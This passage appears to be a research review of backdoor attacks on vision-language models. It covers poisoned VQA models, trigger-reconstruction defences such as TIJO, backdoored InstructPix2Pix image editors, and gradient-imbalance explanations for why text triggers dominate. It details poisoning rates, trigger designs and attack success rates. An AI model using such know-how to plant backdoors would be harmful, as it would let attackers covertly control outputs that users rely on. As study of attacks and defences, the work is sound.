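The headline result (last row of the table) is an ASR of over 98% with 1% of the training data poisoned, achieved by the best of five optimized patches. The other four reached 89% to 91%. Walmer and colleagues compared the optimized patches with five plain colours and five patches cut from ordinary photographs, all with counterexamples.

| Patch type | ASR (%) | Image-only ASR (%) | Question-only ASR (%) |
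|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | 74.39 | 0.03 | 29.07 |
| Cropped from a photograph | 68.66 | 0.01 | 38.84 |
| Optimized | 91.60 | 0.10 | 7.41 |

The cropped patches did worst, although they showed real objects of the kinds that the optimized patches imitated. A crop of purple flowers had an ASR of 70.69% and a question-only ASR of 31.94%, compared with 98.29% and 1.09% for the patch optimized to register as purple flowers. The patch therefore has to produce a strong and consistent response in the detector, not just show a recognisable object. None of the backdoors noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, which was 60.75% in clean models and 60.70% in models with the purple-flowers patch.

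More poisoned data helped the plain patch, but slowly. At a total poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best plain patch had an ASR of 66.72% and a question-only ASR of 45.09%, so the word accounted for most of its successes. At 10%, its ASR was 87.11% and its question-only ASR was 14.14%. The patch therefore added 73 points, compared with 56 at the 1% rate. Some of the patch's signal had therefore passed through the detector in a weak or distorted form, and the model needed more examples to learn it. At 0.1%, the optimized patch had an ASR of 91.08% and a question-only ASR of 1.27%, so it did better on both measures than the plain patch did at 10%.

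Doubling the plain patch's width also helped, bringing its ASR to 89.06% and its question-only ASR to 9.70%, about the level of a typical optimized patch at the original size. At half the original width, even the optimized patch's ASR fell to 79.92%, with a question-only ASR of 19.36%. Placing the patch at random positions made the plain version less effective but had almost no effect on the optimized one.

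### Results across detectors and architectures

For a broader test, Walmer and colleagues made 24 poisoned data sets and trained ten different answering models on each. Half of the data sets used plain patches and half used optimized ones, with equal numbers for each of four detectors. Each data set had its own trigger word and target answer, chosen at random. The poisoning rate was again 1%, with counterexamples. The next table shows each detector's averages over the ten models.

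| Detector | Plain: ASR (%) | Plain: question-only (%) | Optimized: ASR (%) | Optimized: question-only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.8 | 21.8 | 88.2 | 10.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.3 | 20.2 | 94.9 | 3.6 |
| ResNeXt-152 | 80.6 | 17.7 | 94.5 | 3.6 |
| ResNeXt-152++ | 74.1 | 26.0 | 89.9 | 6.2 |

The first three detectors are in order of size, and the backdoor generally works better with the larger ones. The fourth, a modified ResNeXt-152 from a 2020 VQA competition, reverses the trend. Walmer and colleagues suggest that its design changes weaken the backdoor, but they did not test the changes separately.

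These differences could partly come from the patches. Each detector had only three data sets per patch type and its own optimized patches. The choice of patch can matter as much as the choice of detector. With ResNet-50 and the smallest answering model, the three patches in the broad test averaged 88.0%, while the purple-flowers patch had reached 98.3%.

Comparing the answering models is more reliable because all ten were trained on the same data sets. The following table groups them into five families, ordered from lowest to highest accuracy on ordinary questions, and averages the results over the detectors.

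| Model family | Plain: ASR (%) | Plain: question-only (%) | Optimized: ASR (%) | Optimized: question-only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 78.5 | 25.9 | 91.4 | 7.4 |
| MFB and MFH | 78.7 | 26.0 | 92.0 | 7.9 |
| BAN | 75.4 | 20.5 | 91.8 | 5.4 |
| MCAN | 76.5 | 18.6 | 91.8 | 4.5 |
| MMNasNet | 77.0 | 16.1 | 92.4 | 4.5 |

The architecture has little effect on the ASR, but the trigger word alone activates the backdoor less often in the more accurate models. Walmer and colleagues conclude that complex models with a greater capacity to learn are more vulnerable to this attack, but accuracy predicts these false activations better than size does. With plain patches, the question-only ASR is 16.8% for MMNasNet, which has 59 million parameters, and 26.5% for MFH, which has 76 million.

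In every combination of detector, architecture and patch type, the average image-only ASR was below 0.7%. Almost all the errors were text-only activations, even though the counterexamples treat the two triggers symmetrically. A simple explanation is that the answering model can always detect a missing word, but the detector bottleneck can hide whether the patch is missing, because photographs with and without it may look the same in the detector's output. *BackdoorVLM* reports that text-only activation also remains the more common error in current vision-language models trained with counterexamples, which suggests that the asymmetry isn't limited to frozen object detectors.

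### TrojVQA and the search for both triggers

Walmer and colleagues released the models as a collection called TrojVQA so that other researchers could test defences on them. It contains 840 models: 240 clean ones, the 240 with two triggers, and 360 with a single trigger (120 each for words, plain patches and optimized patches).

They made a first attempt at detecting backdoored models by training simple classifiers on the distribution of weights in each model's final layer. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best classifiers scored between 0.53 and 0.61, depending on the type of trigger, which is only slightly better than guessing.

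In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct the triggers instead. The team included four of the original study's five authors. Their defender has the finished model and a few clean examples, but doesn't know the triggers or the target answer. For each possible answer, the defender searches for a word and an image signal that together push the model towards that answer on all the examples. If the model is backdoored, the search should work unusually well for the attacker's chosen answer, so the lowest loss across all answers serves as the suspicion score.

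The frozen detector also made the defender's search harder. If the search starts from a random patch in the photograph, the detector may return no box for the patch, which leaves no indication of how to improve it. Sur and colleagues avoided this by adding a pattern directly to the detector's output, across all 36 boxes, rather than to the photograph. When they added it only to the highest-scoring box, the AUC for backdoors with two triggers fell from 0.92 to 0.72.

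The search ran on words alone, on the image signal alone, and on both together. The table gives the AUC for each kind of backdoor.

| Backdoor | Word search | Image search | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Plain patch only | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimized patch only | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and plain patch | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Word and optimized patch | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
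| All with two triggers | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Searching for triggers in one modality works almost perfectly when the backdoor's only trigger is in that modality, but poorly when the backdoor needs a second trigger in another. The joint search works in both cases, so a defender doesn't have to know which kind of backdoor to look for. Sur and colleagues report that the score for two-trigger backdoors improves from 0.6 to 0.92, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats those figures. But the 0.6 comes from the weight analysis, which doesn't search for triggers. It is fairer to compare the joint search with the search in one modality, which scores 0.67.

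The image search did better than the word search on these backdoors, which is surprising because the models misfire on the word alone but hardly ever on the patch alone. This is possibly because the image search can add any pattern to the detector's output, including patterns that no real patch could produce, and some of these may activate the backdoor without the word. The image search did best on the MCAN and MMNasNet models. Sur and colleagues infer that these architectures are poorly suited to hiding two-trigger backdoors, although these models misfired least in the original study.

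Despite its AUC of 0.92, the joint search classified only 85.6% of the models correctly at its best threshold. Some clean models also produced a very low loss. Sur and colleagues call these cases "natural trojans", in which a word and an image signal together control the answer although nobody planted them. Finding a pair of triggers that works therefore isn't proof of a backdoor. When Sur and colleagues scored models by the recovered pair's success rate instead of the loss, the AUC was only 0.53.

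They also tested STRIP-ViTA, an extension of STRIP that alters the question as well as the image. When set to reject 10% of clean requests, it missed 65% to 77% of requests containing both triggers.

The joint search also recovered the exact trigger word in 75.6% of the two-trigger models, and some of the misses were close, such as "hotpads" for "potholders". Recovering the patch was much harder. When Sur and colleagues converted the image signal back into a visible patch, the patch usually activated the backdoor on almost none of the inputs, and the highest average for any architecture was 27% of inputs. A defender who has the right word may not need the patch, because blocking the word is enough.

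## An image editor that ignores its image trigger

In the question-answering models, a frozen object detector limited how well the rest of the model could learn an image trigger. An image editor has no such detector, and it has to preserve most of the photograph, so a visible detail such as a pair of glasses must be able to reach the output. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that an editor trained with triggers in both the photograph and the text responded almost entirely to the text. They call this backdoor modality collapse, meaning that every modality has a trigger but some of the triggers have a negligible effect on the backdoor.

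Wang and colleagues published the study in April 2026 at *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop at the large machine-learning conference ICLR, rather than in the main programme. The paper is short and has no appendix, so it leaves out several details of the experiments.

### The editor and its training

The editor was InstructPix2Pix. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, describe how they trained it on examples that they generated with a language model, GPT-3, and a picture generator, Stable Diffusion. During training, random noise ε covers an encoded version of the desired picture, and the network has to predict that noise:

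loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, E(photograph), T(text), t)‖²

Here zₜ is the noisy picture, t is the noise level, E and T are the encoders for the photograph and the text, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. In a poisoned example, the desired picture is the attacker's cat. When the noise is light, the cat is still visible in zₜ, so the network doesn't need a trigger. It therefore learns about the triggers mainly from heavily noised examples, where only the photograph and the text indicate which picture the noise hides.

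Wang and colleagues fine-tuned this editor with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. They used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and held back a tenth of it for testing. In the clean examples, the text was a caption describing the face and the desired output was the same photograph, so the fine-tuning task was to copy the input, although the original editor could follow instructions.

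The triggers and the cat came from earlier work. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) used image triggers in models that generate pictures without a text prompt, and caption triggers in text-to-image models, but never used the two together. Wang and colleagues paired a white box with the nonsense word "mignneko", eyeglasses with "anonymous", and a stop sign with "latte coffee".

They trained an editor for each pair with both joint-only and mixed poisoning, at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, for a total of 18 settings. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 16 examples each, or 8,000 steps for mixed poisoning at 1%. One can estimate from these figures how many poisoned examples of each kind an editor processed.

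| Poisoning | Rate | Image trigger only | Text trigger only | Both triggers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-only | 1% | 0 | 0 | 640 | 640 |
| Joint-only | 5% | 0 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Joint-only | 10% | 0 | 0 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Mixed | 1% | 1,280 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 3,840 |
| Mixed | 5% | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 9,600 |
| Mixed | 10% | 6,400 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 19,200 |

The two protocols use different amounts of poisoned data at every poisoning rate. Mixed poisoning at rate r alters 3r of the data, so it gave the editor three times as many poisoned examples at 5% and 10%, and six times as many at 1% because of the longer training. A difference between the protocols could therefore come from the amount of poisoned data instead of its composition. This matters less for the main finding, because the text trigger still dominated even though mixed poisoning gave the editor more exposure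 to the image trigger.

### Results by trigger pair

The last column of the next table is the effect of the image trigger alone, calculated as TMA image − CTI/2. A complete change from the photograph to the cat gives a value of roughly 1.

| Trigger pair | Poisoning | Rate | TMA image | TMA text | CTI | Image trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box + "mignneko" | Mixed | 1% | 0.0094 | 0.9550 | −0.0192 | 0.019 |
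| | Mixed | 5% | 0.0060 | 0.9743 | −0.0089 | 0.010 |
| | Mixed | 10% | 0.0340 | 0.8869 | −0.0668 | 0.067 |
| | Joint-only | 1% | 0.0052 | 0.9371 | −0.0056 | 0.008 |
| | Joint-only | 5% | 0.0045 | 0.9532 | −0.0086 | 0.009 |
| | Joint-only | 10% | 0.0040 | 0.9747 | −0.0102 | 0.009 |
| Eyeglasses + "anonymous" | Mixed | 1% | 0.1107 | 0.8329 | −0.2014 | 0.211 |
| | Mixed | 5% | 0.1200 | 0.7376 | −0.2174 | 0.229 |
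| | Mixed | 10% | 0.1404 | 0.7469 | −0.1459 | 0.213 |
| | Joint-only | 1% | 0.0932 | 0.8533 | −0.1824 | 0.184 |
| | Joint-only | 5% | 0.1063 | 0.8907 | −0.2185 | 0.216 |
| | Joint-only | 10% | 0.1065 | 0.8947 | −0.2149 | 0.214 |
| Stop sign + "latte coffee" | Mixed | 1% | 0.0041 | 0.9687 | −0.0114 | 0.010 |
| | Mixed | 5% | 0.0043 | 0.9280 | −0.0094 | 0.009 |
| | Mixed | 10% | 0.0053 | 0.9580 | −0.0109 | 0.011 |
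| | Joint-only | 1% | 0.0045 | 0.9830 | −0.0093 | 0.009 |
| | Joint-only | 5% | 0.0048 | 1.0033 | −0.0101 | 0.010 |
| | Joint-only | 10% | 0.0045 | 1.0036 | −0.0099 | 0.009 |

The stop sign shows the collapse most clearly, with about 1% of the effect of "latte coffee" in all six settings. The white box is nearly as weak, except with mixed poisoning at 10%, where its effect rises to 0.067. The editor may have been starting to learn the white box in that setting, or the rise could be chance.

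The eyeglasses are harder to classify. Alone, they have about a fifth to a quarter of the effect of "anonymous", which is small but not obviously negligible, and the definition of backdoor modality collapse sets no cut-off. Wang and colleagues count all three pairs as collapse. For the eyeglasses, that is reasonable if the attacker already controls the text, since adding the glasses then changes the result very little, but it is less convincing if the attacker can only alter photographs.

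It's also unclear how much of the eyeglasses' effect comes from the backdoor. After joint-only poisoning, in which the editor never saw the trigger glasses without the trigger word, the effect is 0.18 to 0.22. After mixed poisoning, in which up to a tenth of the training set paired the glasses alone with the cat, it is 0.21 to 0.23. If the effect mainly reflected what the editor had learned about the glasses, those extra examples should have raised it more. The pattern would fit better if glasses left in the output were shifting the CLIP score. But a stop sign or a white box would presumably remain in the output too, and their effects are mostly around 0.01, so CLIP would have to be much more sensitive to glasses on a face.

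Sample pictures show that some of the effect is real. Wang and colleagues ran five photographs with the same text through editors trained with mixed poisoning at 5%. With the image trigger alone, most outputs resembled the ordinary ones, but the eyeglasses produced the cat for at least one photograph. With the text trigger, the editors almost always returned the cat, and adding the image trigger made no visible difference.

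CTI is negative in all 18 settings. This result is closely connected to text dominance, though Wang and colleagues list the two as separate findings. The image trigger adds almost nothing to the text trigger in nearly every setting, so CTI roughly equals the value in the last column of the table with its sign reversed. Because the effect has a ceiling, these negative values are not evidence of interference.

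### Dominance under mixed poisoning

Text dominance after joint-only poisoning is easy to explain, because an editor that has learned the trigger word already returns the cat on every poisoned example.

The same explanation doesn't work for mixed poisoning. A third of those poisoned examples contain the image trigger but no trigger word, so the editor can't use the word to identify them. Only the either-trigger rule fits the data, yet the editors trained on the stop sign behaved almost exactly as the text-only rule predicts. With mixed poisoning at 10%, a tenth of the whole training set paired a stop sign alone with the cat, but the stop sign alone moved the output only 1% of the way toward the cat. Unless the editor had memorised individual training photographs, it was still getting most of those examples wrong when training ended.

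Unlike the counterexamples in the question-answering models, mixed poisoning never penalises reliance on the word alone, because the cat is the right output whenever the word appears. It only penalises failing to respond to the image trigger, and in these experiments that was not enough to make the editor respond to it.

### The image triggers trained alone

Wang and colleagues trained separate editors with a single trigger each to check whether the image triggers could work in this editor at all. The table gives the attack success rate and the rate at which clean inputs produced the cat.

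| Trigger pair | Image trigger: ASR (%) | Image trigger: clean inputs (%) | Text trigger: ASR (%) | Text trigger: clean inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box + "mignneko" | 77.6 | 1.8 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| Eyeglasses + "anonymous" | 60.9 | 3.6 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| Stop sign + "latte coffee" | 69.8 | 0.1 | 99.6 | 0.0 |

The editor can therefore learn all three image triggers, but it learns them less well than the trigger words, which succeed on virtually every input. *TrojanEdit* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that text triggers work better than image triggers in this editor, with success rates of at least 90% for most text triggers and 52% to 75% for image triggers. It also reported that ordinary training on both triggers produced a backdoor that needed only the text.

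The eyeglasses trigger has the highest rate of false activations. CelebA includes people who wear real glasses. The clean examples train the editor to copy them, which conflicts with training it to turn faces with the trigger glasses into a cat. This conflict might explain both the false activations and the low success rate, although Wang and colleagues don't report which clean photographs produced the cat.

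But weakness alone doesn't explain the collapse. If the stop sign had kept its own success rate when the editor also learned a word, it would still have worked on about 70% of photographs and had an effect of roughly 0.7. Its effect in the editors trained on both triggers was about 0.01. The ranking of the image triggers also changed. The white box was the most successful alone but contributed little when paired with "mignneko", while the eyeglasses were the least successful alone and contributed the most. Learning a word at the same time seems to weaken the image trigger, and the trigger's own success rate doesn't predict by how much.

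Wang and colleagues don't give the poisoning rate for the control, which weakens this comparison. If they used a rate of 10% or less and the usual 4,000 steps, the editors with mixed poisoning at 10% were trained on the image trigger alone at least as often as the control editors were, and also on examples with both triggers. Lack of exposure then couldn't explain the difference, but it could if the control's rate was much higher. The paper also doesn't define a successful attack in the control or give single-trigger success rates for the editors trained on both triggers, so the comparison has to rely on the CLIP score.

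### Two proposed explanations

Wang and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is an imbalance in optimisation. Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss fastest. They propose that the text trigger produces stronger and more consistent gradients, so the model learns to use the text as a shortcut and neglects the image.

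The other proposed cause is how the network represents its inputs. Photographs and text are very different kinds of data, so their encodings may align poorly. A photograph also has far more dimensions than text. Wang and colleagues think the network may therefore compress the photograph and discard fine details, including the trigger, in favour of the more compact text.

The experiments don't test either proposed cause directly. Wang and colleagues didn't measure gradients during training or examine the network's internal representations. They cite the control as support for both causes, but it only rules out the possibility that the image trigger doesn't work, which leaves many other explanations.

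The results raise problems for each explanation. Gradient imbalance fits joint-only poisoning well. With mixed poisoning, though, the gradients from examples with the word should shrink once the editor has learned the word, while examples with only the image trigger should continue to produce large ones. This should shift the balance towards the image trigger. Perhaps 4,000 steps were too few for that shift, and measuring the image trigger's effect at intervals during a longer run would show whether it eventually rises.

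Lost detail is hard to reconcile with the clean task, which requires the editor to reproduce the whole photograph, including details such as glasses or a stop sign. The control also shows that enough of the trigger gets through the image encoder for the network to learn it. A weaker version of the idea could still be right, in which the network keeps the information and uses it to copy the picture but doesn't learn to treat it as a trigger.

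### How far the results extend

All 18 settings use one editor and one collection of faces. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so small differences between settings are hard to interpret. For instance, the total effect of both triggers was lower with mixed than with joint-only poisoning in seven of the nine matched pairs of settings, but another training run might reverse some of those differences. Text dominance is much less likely to be due to chance, because the text trigger's TMA is at least five times the image trigger's in every setting, across all three pairs.

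The copying task may have made the text trigger easier to learn. The caption adds no information that isn't already in the photograph, so the editor can ignore all ordinary text and respond only to one unusual word. In normal use, the instruction determines what to change, so the editor would have to recognise the trigger among words it also needs. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the fine-tuned editors could still follow instructions.

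LoRA could favour the text too. Developers usually attach it to a network's attention layers, which is where InstructPix2Pix receives its text. The encoded photograph enters at the first layer, which this usual form of LoRA leaves unchanged. Wang and colleagues don't say which layers they adapted. If the control editors used the same arrangement, it didn't prevent them from learning image triggers, but it may have made the words quicker to learn.

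The image triggers were also all visible objects that covered part of the photograph. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same editor on real editing instructions and used a faint watermark across the whole photograph as the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, their best watermark succeeded on 95.6% of inputs, close to the 99.6% that Wang and colleagues achieved with words as triggers.

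Spreading the trigger out was not enough on its own. Chen and colleagues also added a term to the loss that compares the generated picture with the target. With the ordinary loss, the same watermark succeeded on 62.4% of inputs, and 11.2% of clean photographs also produced the target. These results are no better than those for the white box or the stop sign. An attacker who only supplies data can't change the loss and so still faces the gap between image and text triggers.

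The choice of watermark also mattered. The other two reached 89.4% and 55.2% with the added term, and the most successful watermark was the one that changed the image encoder's output most. This agrees with Walmer and colleagues' observation that an image trigger has to produce a clear signal in the encoder, though three watermarks are a small sample and the weakest had a smaller training batch. Chen and colleagues planted no text trigger, so their results don't show whether a watermark that works on 95.6% of photographs would stay effective in an editor that was also learning a trigger word.

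## Whether stronger gradients explain dominance

The leading explanation for text dominance is gradient imbalance, the first of the two causes that Wang and colleagues proposed. On this account, the model first learns whichever trigger reduces the training loss fastest, which leaves little error for learning the other. Guo and colleagues had already proposed this in the May 2025 version of their TrojanEdit paper, along with a proof and a training method meant to correct the imbalance. Neither group published measurements of the gradients.

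The idea comes from research on ordinary multimodal training, including Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*. Suppose a model adds a score from its text encoder to a score from its image encoder:

score = text score + image score

Each encoder's gradient is the remaining error in the total score, multiplied by a factor specific to that encoder. If the text score alone brings the total to its target, the error is zero for both encoders, so the image encoder stops learning even if it has learned almost nothing. Peng and colleagues report that the better-performing modality usually dominates training in this way and leaves the other poorly trained.

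### Two triggers that always occur together

A small calculation shows how a difference in strength becomes dominance. The numbers here are an illustration, not experimental results. Every poisoned example contains a trigger word with a signal strength of 3 and an image patch with a strength of 1. The model should give a score of 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is:

score = 3 × word weight + 1 × patch weight

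Training changes each weight in proportion to the error times the strength of its signal, so the word's weight grows three times as fast as the patch's. If both weights start at zero, they reach 0.3 and 0.1, where the score is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and training stops. The word contributes 90% of the score and the patch 10%. The ratio is 9 to 1 rather than 3 to 1 because a stronger signal makes the weight grow faster and also makes each unit of weight contribute more.

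With more layers, the split becomes more uneven. In a two-layer diagonal model, each trigger has its own chain of two weights, and the model multiplies them together. The gradient for one weight in the chain is now also proportional to the other, so a chain that has grown larger also grows faster. If all the weights start at the same value and the patch's product has grown by a factor g, the word's product has grown by g³. With starting weights of 0.1, both products start at 0.01, and training stops when

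0.03g³ + 0.01g = 1

The solution is g ≈ 3.18, which gives the word about 97% of the effect and the patch 3%. Smaller starting weights or a third layer make the split more extreme.

| Model | Starting value of each weight | Word's share | Patch's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Two layers | 0.1 | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| Two layers | 0.01 | 99.85% | 0.15% |
| Three layers | 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

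Suppose the model gives the attacker's output whenever the score exceeds 0.5. In every row, the word alone would then succeed 100% of the time and the patch alone 0%, even though the patch supplies a tenth of the score in the one-layer model. Success rates can therefore make the imbalance inside a model look larger than it is.

This helps explain why, in the question-answering models, a trigger word suppressed an optimized patch that was only about three percentage points less reliable on its own. If the strengths in the illustration are 1.03 and 1, and the weights start at 0.01, the two-layer model divides the effect 57% to 43% and the three-layer model 98% to 2%. With a threshold of 0.5, both models follow the text-only rule. Success rates aren't signal strengths, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a small advantage can be enough for one trigger to dominate. Measuring the question-answering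 models' scores for the attacker's answer, not just whether they give it, would show how uneven the split was.

We can also train the same one-layer model to convergence on the other kinds of poisoned data. The next table gives the score for each combination of triggers when the groups are of equal size.

| Training data | Word alone | Patch alone | Both | Rule at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
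| Joint-only poisoning | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | text-only |
| Mixed poisoning | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | either-trigger |
| Joint poisoning with counterexamples | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | both-trigger |

With mixed poisoning or counterexamples, both triggers reach the same final scores despite their unequal strengths. Strength affects only how long the model takes to reach those scores. Stronger gradients therefore determine which rule the model learns only under joint-only poisoning, where the data fit more than one rule.

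The image editor doesn't fit this pattern, because it remained text-dominated after mixed poisoning. The illustration makes it plausible that the editor's training was too short. In the one-layer model with mixed poisoning, the slowest part of learning takes about 13 times as long as the fastest, and deeper models with small starting weights can take much longer.

However, *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) cites earlier evidence that longer training can't recover information that a network missed early on. If this applies to triggers, an editor that learns the image trigger poorly at first may never learn it well, and the trigger's effect would level off during a longer run instead of continuing to rise.

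### Starting weights and the place of fusion

In the illustration, both triggers start with equal weights. Real networks usually start with random weights, and Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Modality Competition* that these initial weights can determine which modality the model learns. They study a late-fusion classifier, which processes each modality in a separate one-layer encoder and adds the results near the end. Every class has a recognisable feature in both modalities, but in a small share of examples, a modality's feature is too weak to identify the class.

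A network trained on one modality learns the features well and fails mainly on the weak examples. When trained on both, it still classifies every training example correctly, but it learns each class's feature from only one modality. Early in training, a weight's growth rate is roughly proportional to the weight raised to a power of at least two, so a slight lead becomes a large one. For example, if the power is two and two weights start at 0.011 and 0.010, the smaller is still just under 0.1 when the larger reaches 1.

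The modality with stronger features usually wins, but the proof gives the weaker one a non-negligible chance of winning even when the difference in strength is extreme. Under the theorem, a losing encoder tested alone has an error rate of at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Huang, Lin and colleagues overstate this guaranteed damage when they describe it as almost random guessing, because random guessing among K classes has an error rate of 1 − 1/K, while an error rate of 1/K could come from failing on a single class.

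The class-by-class result applies well to backdoors because, if the attacker's output behaves like one more class, a model can use both text and images for its ordinary task and still learn only one trigger. Huang, Lin and colleagues saw something similar when classifying items from pictures and text. After joint training, the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero on some classes, such as "fabric", that an image-only model could partly recognise.

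If random starting weights often determined which trigger dominated, the patch should sometimes dominate instead of the word. This didn't happen in any of the 16 question-answering models that Walmer and colleagues trained without counterexamples, but 16 models are too few to rule out the patch dominating occasionally. If the patch had a one-in-ten chance of dominating in each model, the word would still dominate in all 16 about 19% of the time.

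The theorem doesn't cover mixed poisoning either, because it assumes that the winning modality's feature is rarely weak, and in mixed poisoning a third of the poisoned examples lack the text trigger. The theorem also doesn't describe fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones. InstructPix2Pix started as a text-to-image model and gained its photograph input later, so its text pathway may have had an advantage from the earlier training.

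*Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (Zhang, Latham and Saxe, 2023) examines how training depends on the layer where a network combines its modalities. Each layer of a linear network only multiplies and adds, so researchers can calculate how training proceeds. A network that combines the modalities in its first layer learns from both at the same time. If it combines them in a later layer, it learns one before the other, and the delay is longer the deeper that layer is. The delay also depends on the starting weights and on how closely the modalities are correlated.

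In the extreme case, where the two modalities are perfectly correlated, the network never learns the second. Once it has learned the first, it can learn the second only if doing so helps predict the remaining error. Joint-only poisoning creates this correlation because the two triggers always appear together.

The one-layer and two-layer models in the illustration correspond to the two kinds of fusion. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, reports that training a fully connected linear network favours the same kind of solution as training a single layer, whereas training a diagonal network favours sparse solutions, which rely on few inputs. A fully connected network mixes the triggers from the start, as in early fusion, while a diagonal network keeps them separate, as in late fusion. Early fusion should therefore divide the effect between the triggers less extremely,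 though not necessarily evenly. If the word has a 90% share, the backdoor is still text-only at a threshold of 0.5.

The trigger a model learns faster isn't necessarily the more useful one either. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) constructs data on which a late-fusion model first learns a modality that reduces the loss less than the other would. This is called "superficial modality preference". Comparing how well two triggers work alone after full training therefore doesn't show which one a model will learn when it has both.

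All of these proofs concern simplified networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) warns that conclusions from wide, shallow networks don't carry over to the deep networks used in practice. In its experiments, deep networks had critical early periods for learning to combine two sources even when the sources were equally informative, such as the left and right images of a stereo pair, so unequal signals aren't the only cause of poor fusion.

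### Evidence from changing the gradients

Changing the gradients during training is a more direct test than observing which modality dominates. Peng and colleagues estimate how much each modality contributes to the correct prediction and adjust the gradients according to the difference between their contributions. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) develops the method further. One version reduces the dominant modality's gradient, and another randomly drops some of that modality's features before prediction. Wei and colleagues report considerable improvements across several multimodal tasks, which supports the view that the dominant modality had been limiting how much the model learned from the other.

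However, gradient size may not fully explain dominance. *Classifier-guided Gradient Modulation for Enhanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) finds that the dominant modality also pulls the direction of the whole model's updates towards its own. Its method calculates a separate direction for each modality by replacing the others with zeros or other fixed values, then steers the model towards a weighted average of these directions. If direction matters for triggers too, equalising the sizes of their gradients might not be enough to prevent one from dominating.

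These methods aim to improve accuracy on ordinary tasks, where each modality usually adds some information, but a second trigger in joint-only poisoning adds none. Balancing the gradients may still change how the model divides the backdoor effect between the triggers, but the loss does not favor an even division.

### Noise in shared neurons

In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue instead that a modality collapses when the same neurons in the fusion layers process both its noise and useful features from another modality. The model can't remove the noise without losing those features, and the noise cancels out whatever the weaker modality could have contributed. They attribute this sharing of neurons to training, which tends to change a layer's weights in only a few independent directions, too few for each feature to have its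 own.

This could explain why the image trigger remained weak after mixed poisoning. A stop sign appears among many other details unrelated to the attacker's cat, and adding examples doesn't remove those details. It would also fit the finding that the image trigger worked when the editor learned no trigger word, because the noise then had no competing text feature to interfere with. Chaudhuri and colleagues didn't study backdoors, so this application of their theory is speculative.

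Chaudhuri and colleagues' main experiment uses MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. As they gave more weight to a modality the model had been ignoring, the number of independent directions in the combined representation fell, dropping sharply at about four times the original weight. They conclude that the model was forcing the extra information through neurons the modalities already shared. The drop disappeared when they trained the weak modality's encoder to imitate the strong one's, a technique called knowledge distillation, or used their own method for separating the features.

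The gains in accuracy were small. For one existing model, the AUC for predicting whether a patient would die rose from 0.920 to 0.935 with distillation and to 0.938 with the new method. The AUC for predicting readmission rose from 0.735 to 0.740 with distillation and to 0.760 with the new method. These improvements fit the theory, but better encoders could raise accuracy for other reasons.

The mathematics also has gaps. One result is a lower bound on the share of neurons that handle more than one modality, and the bound is described as growing quadratically with the number of modalities, m. But if all the encoders have outputs of the same size, it simplifies to (m − 1)/m, which is 1/2 for two modalities, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four, so it levels off. The theorem on interference depends on pairs of features of which at least one helps predict the label, but the formal definition requires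 their information about the label to add up to zero. Information in this sense can't be negative, so neither feature could help.

The theory assumes that the modalities supply complementary information, but triggers that always appear together supply the same information. Even so, the two explanations predict different results for an image editor. Strengthening the image trigger's gradient should be enough if weak gradients are the problem. It should help much less if the problem is noise in shared neurons, unless the encoder also learns to separate the trigger from the rest of the photograph.

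### TrojanEdit's rebalancing experiment

TrojanEdit appears to test the gradient explanation directly in backdoored editors. Guo and colleagues used a small white patch as the image trigger and an exclamation mark as the text trigger, with a poisoning rate of 4%. They rescaled the gradients for the two triggers during training and tested the result on the editors InstructPix2Pix, SDEdit-OC, T2L and SDEdit-E.

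With both triggers present, the attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of inputs when the target was a fixed picture and 95% to 98% when it was a black-and-white style. A more informative comparison, on InstructPix2Pix with and without rebalancing, also tests each trigger alone.

| Triggers present | ASR without rebalancing (%) | ASR with rebalancing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0 | 0 |
| Text only | 96.45 | 0 |
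| Both | 96.35 | 98.83 |

Without rebalancing, the backdoor follows the text-only rule, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' results. With rebalancing, it follows the both-trigger rule almost perfectly. If the rescaling alone caused this change, the result would be strong evidence that gradient sizes control how the editor divides the effect.

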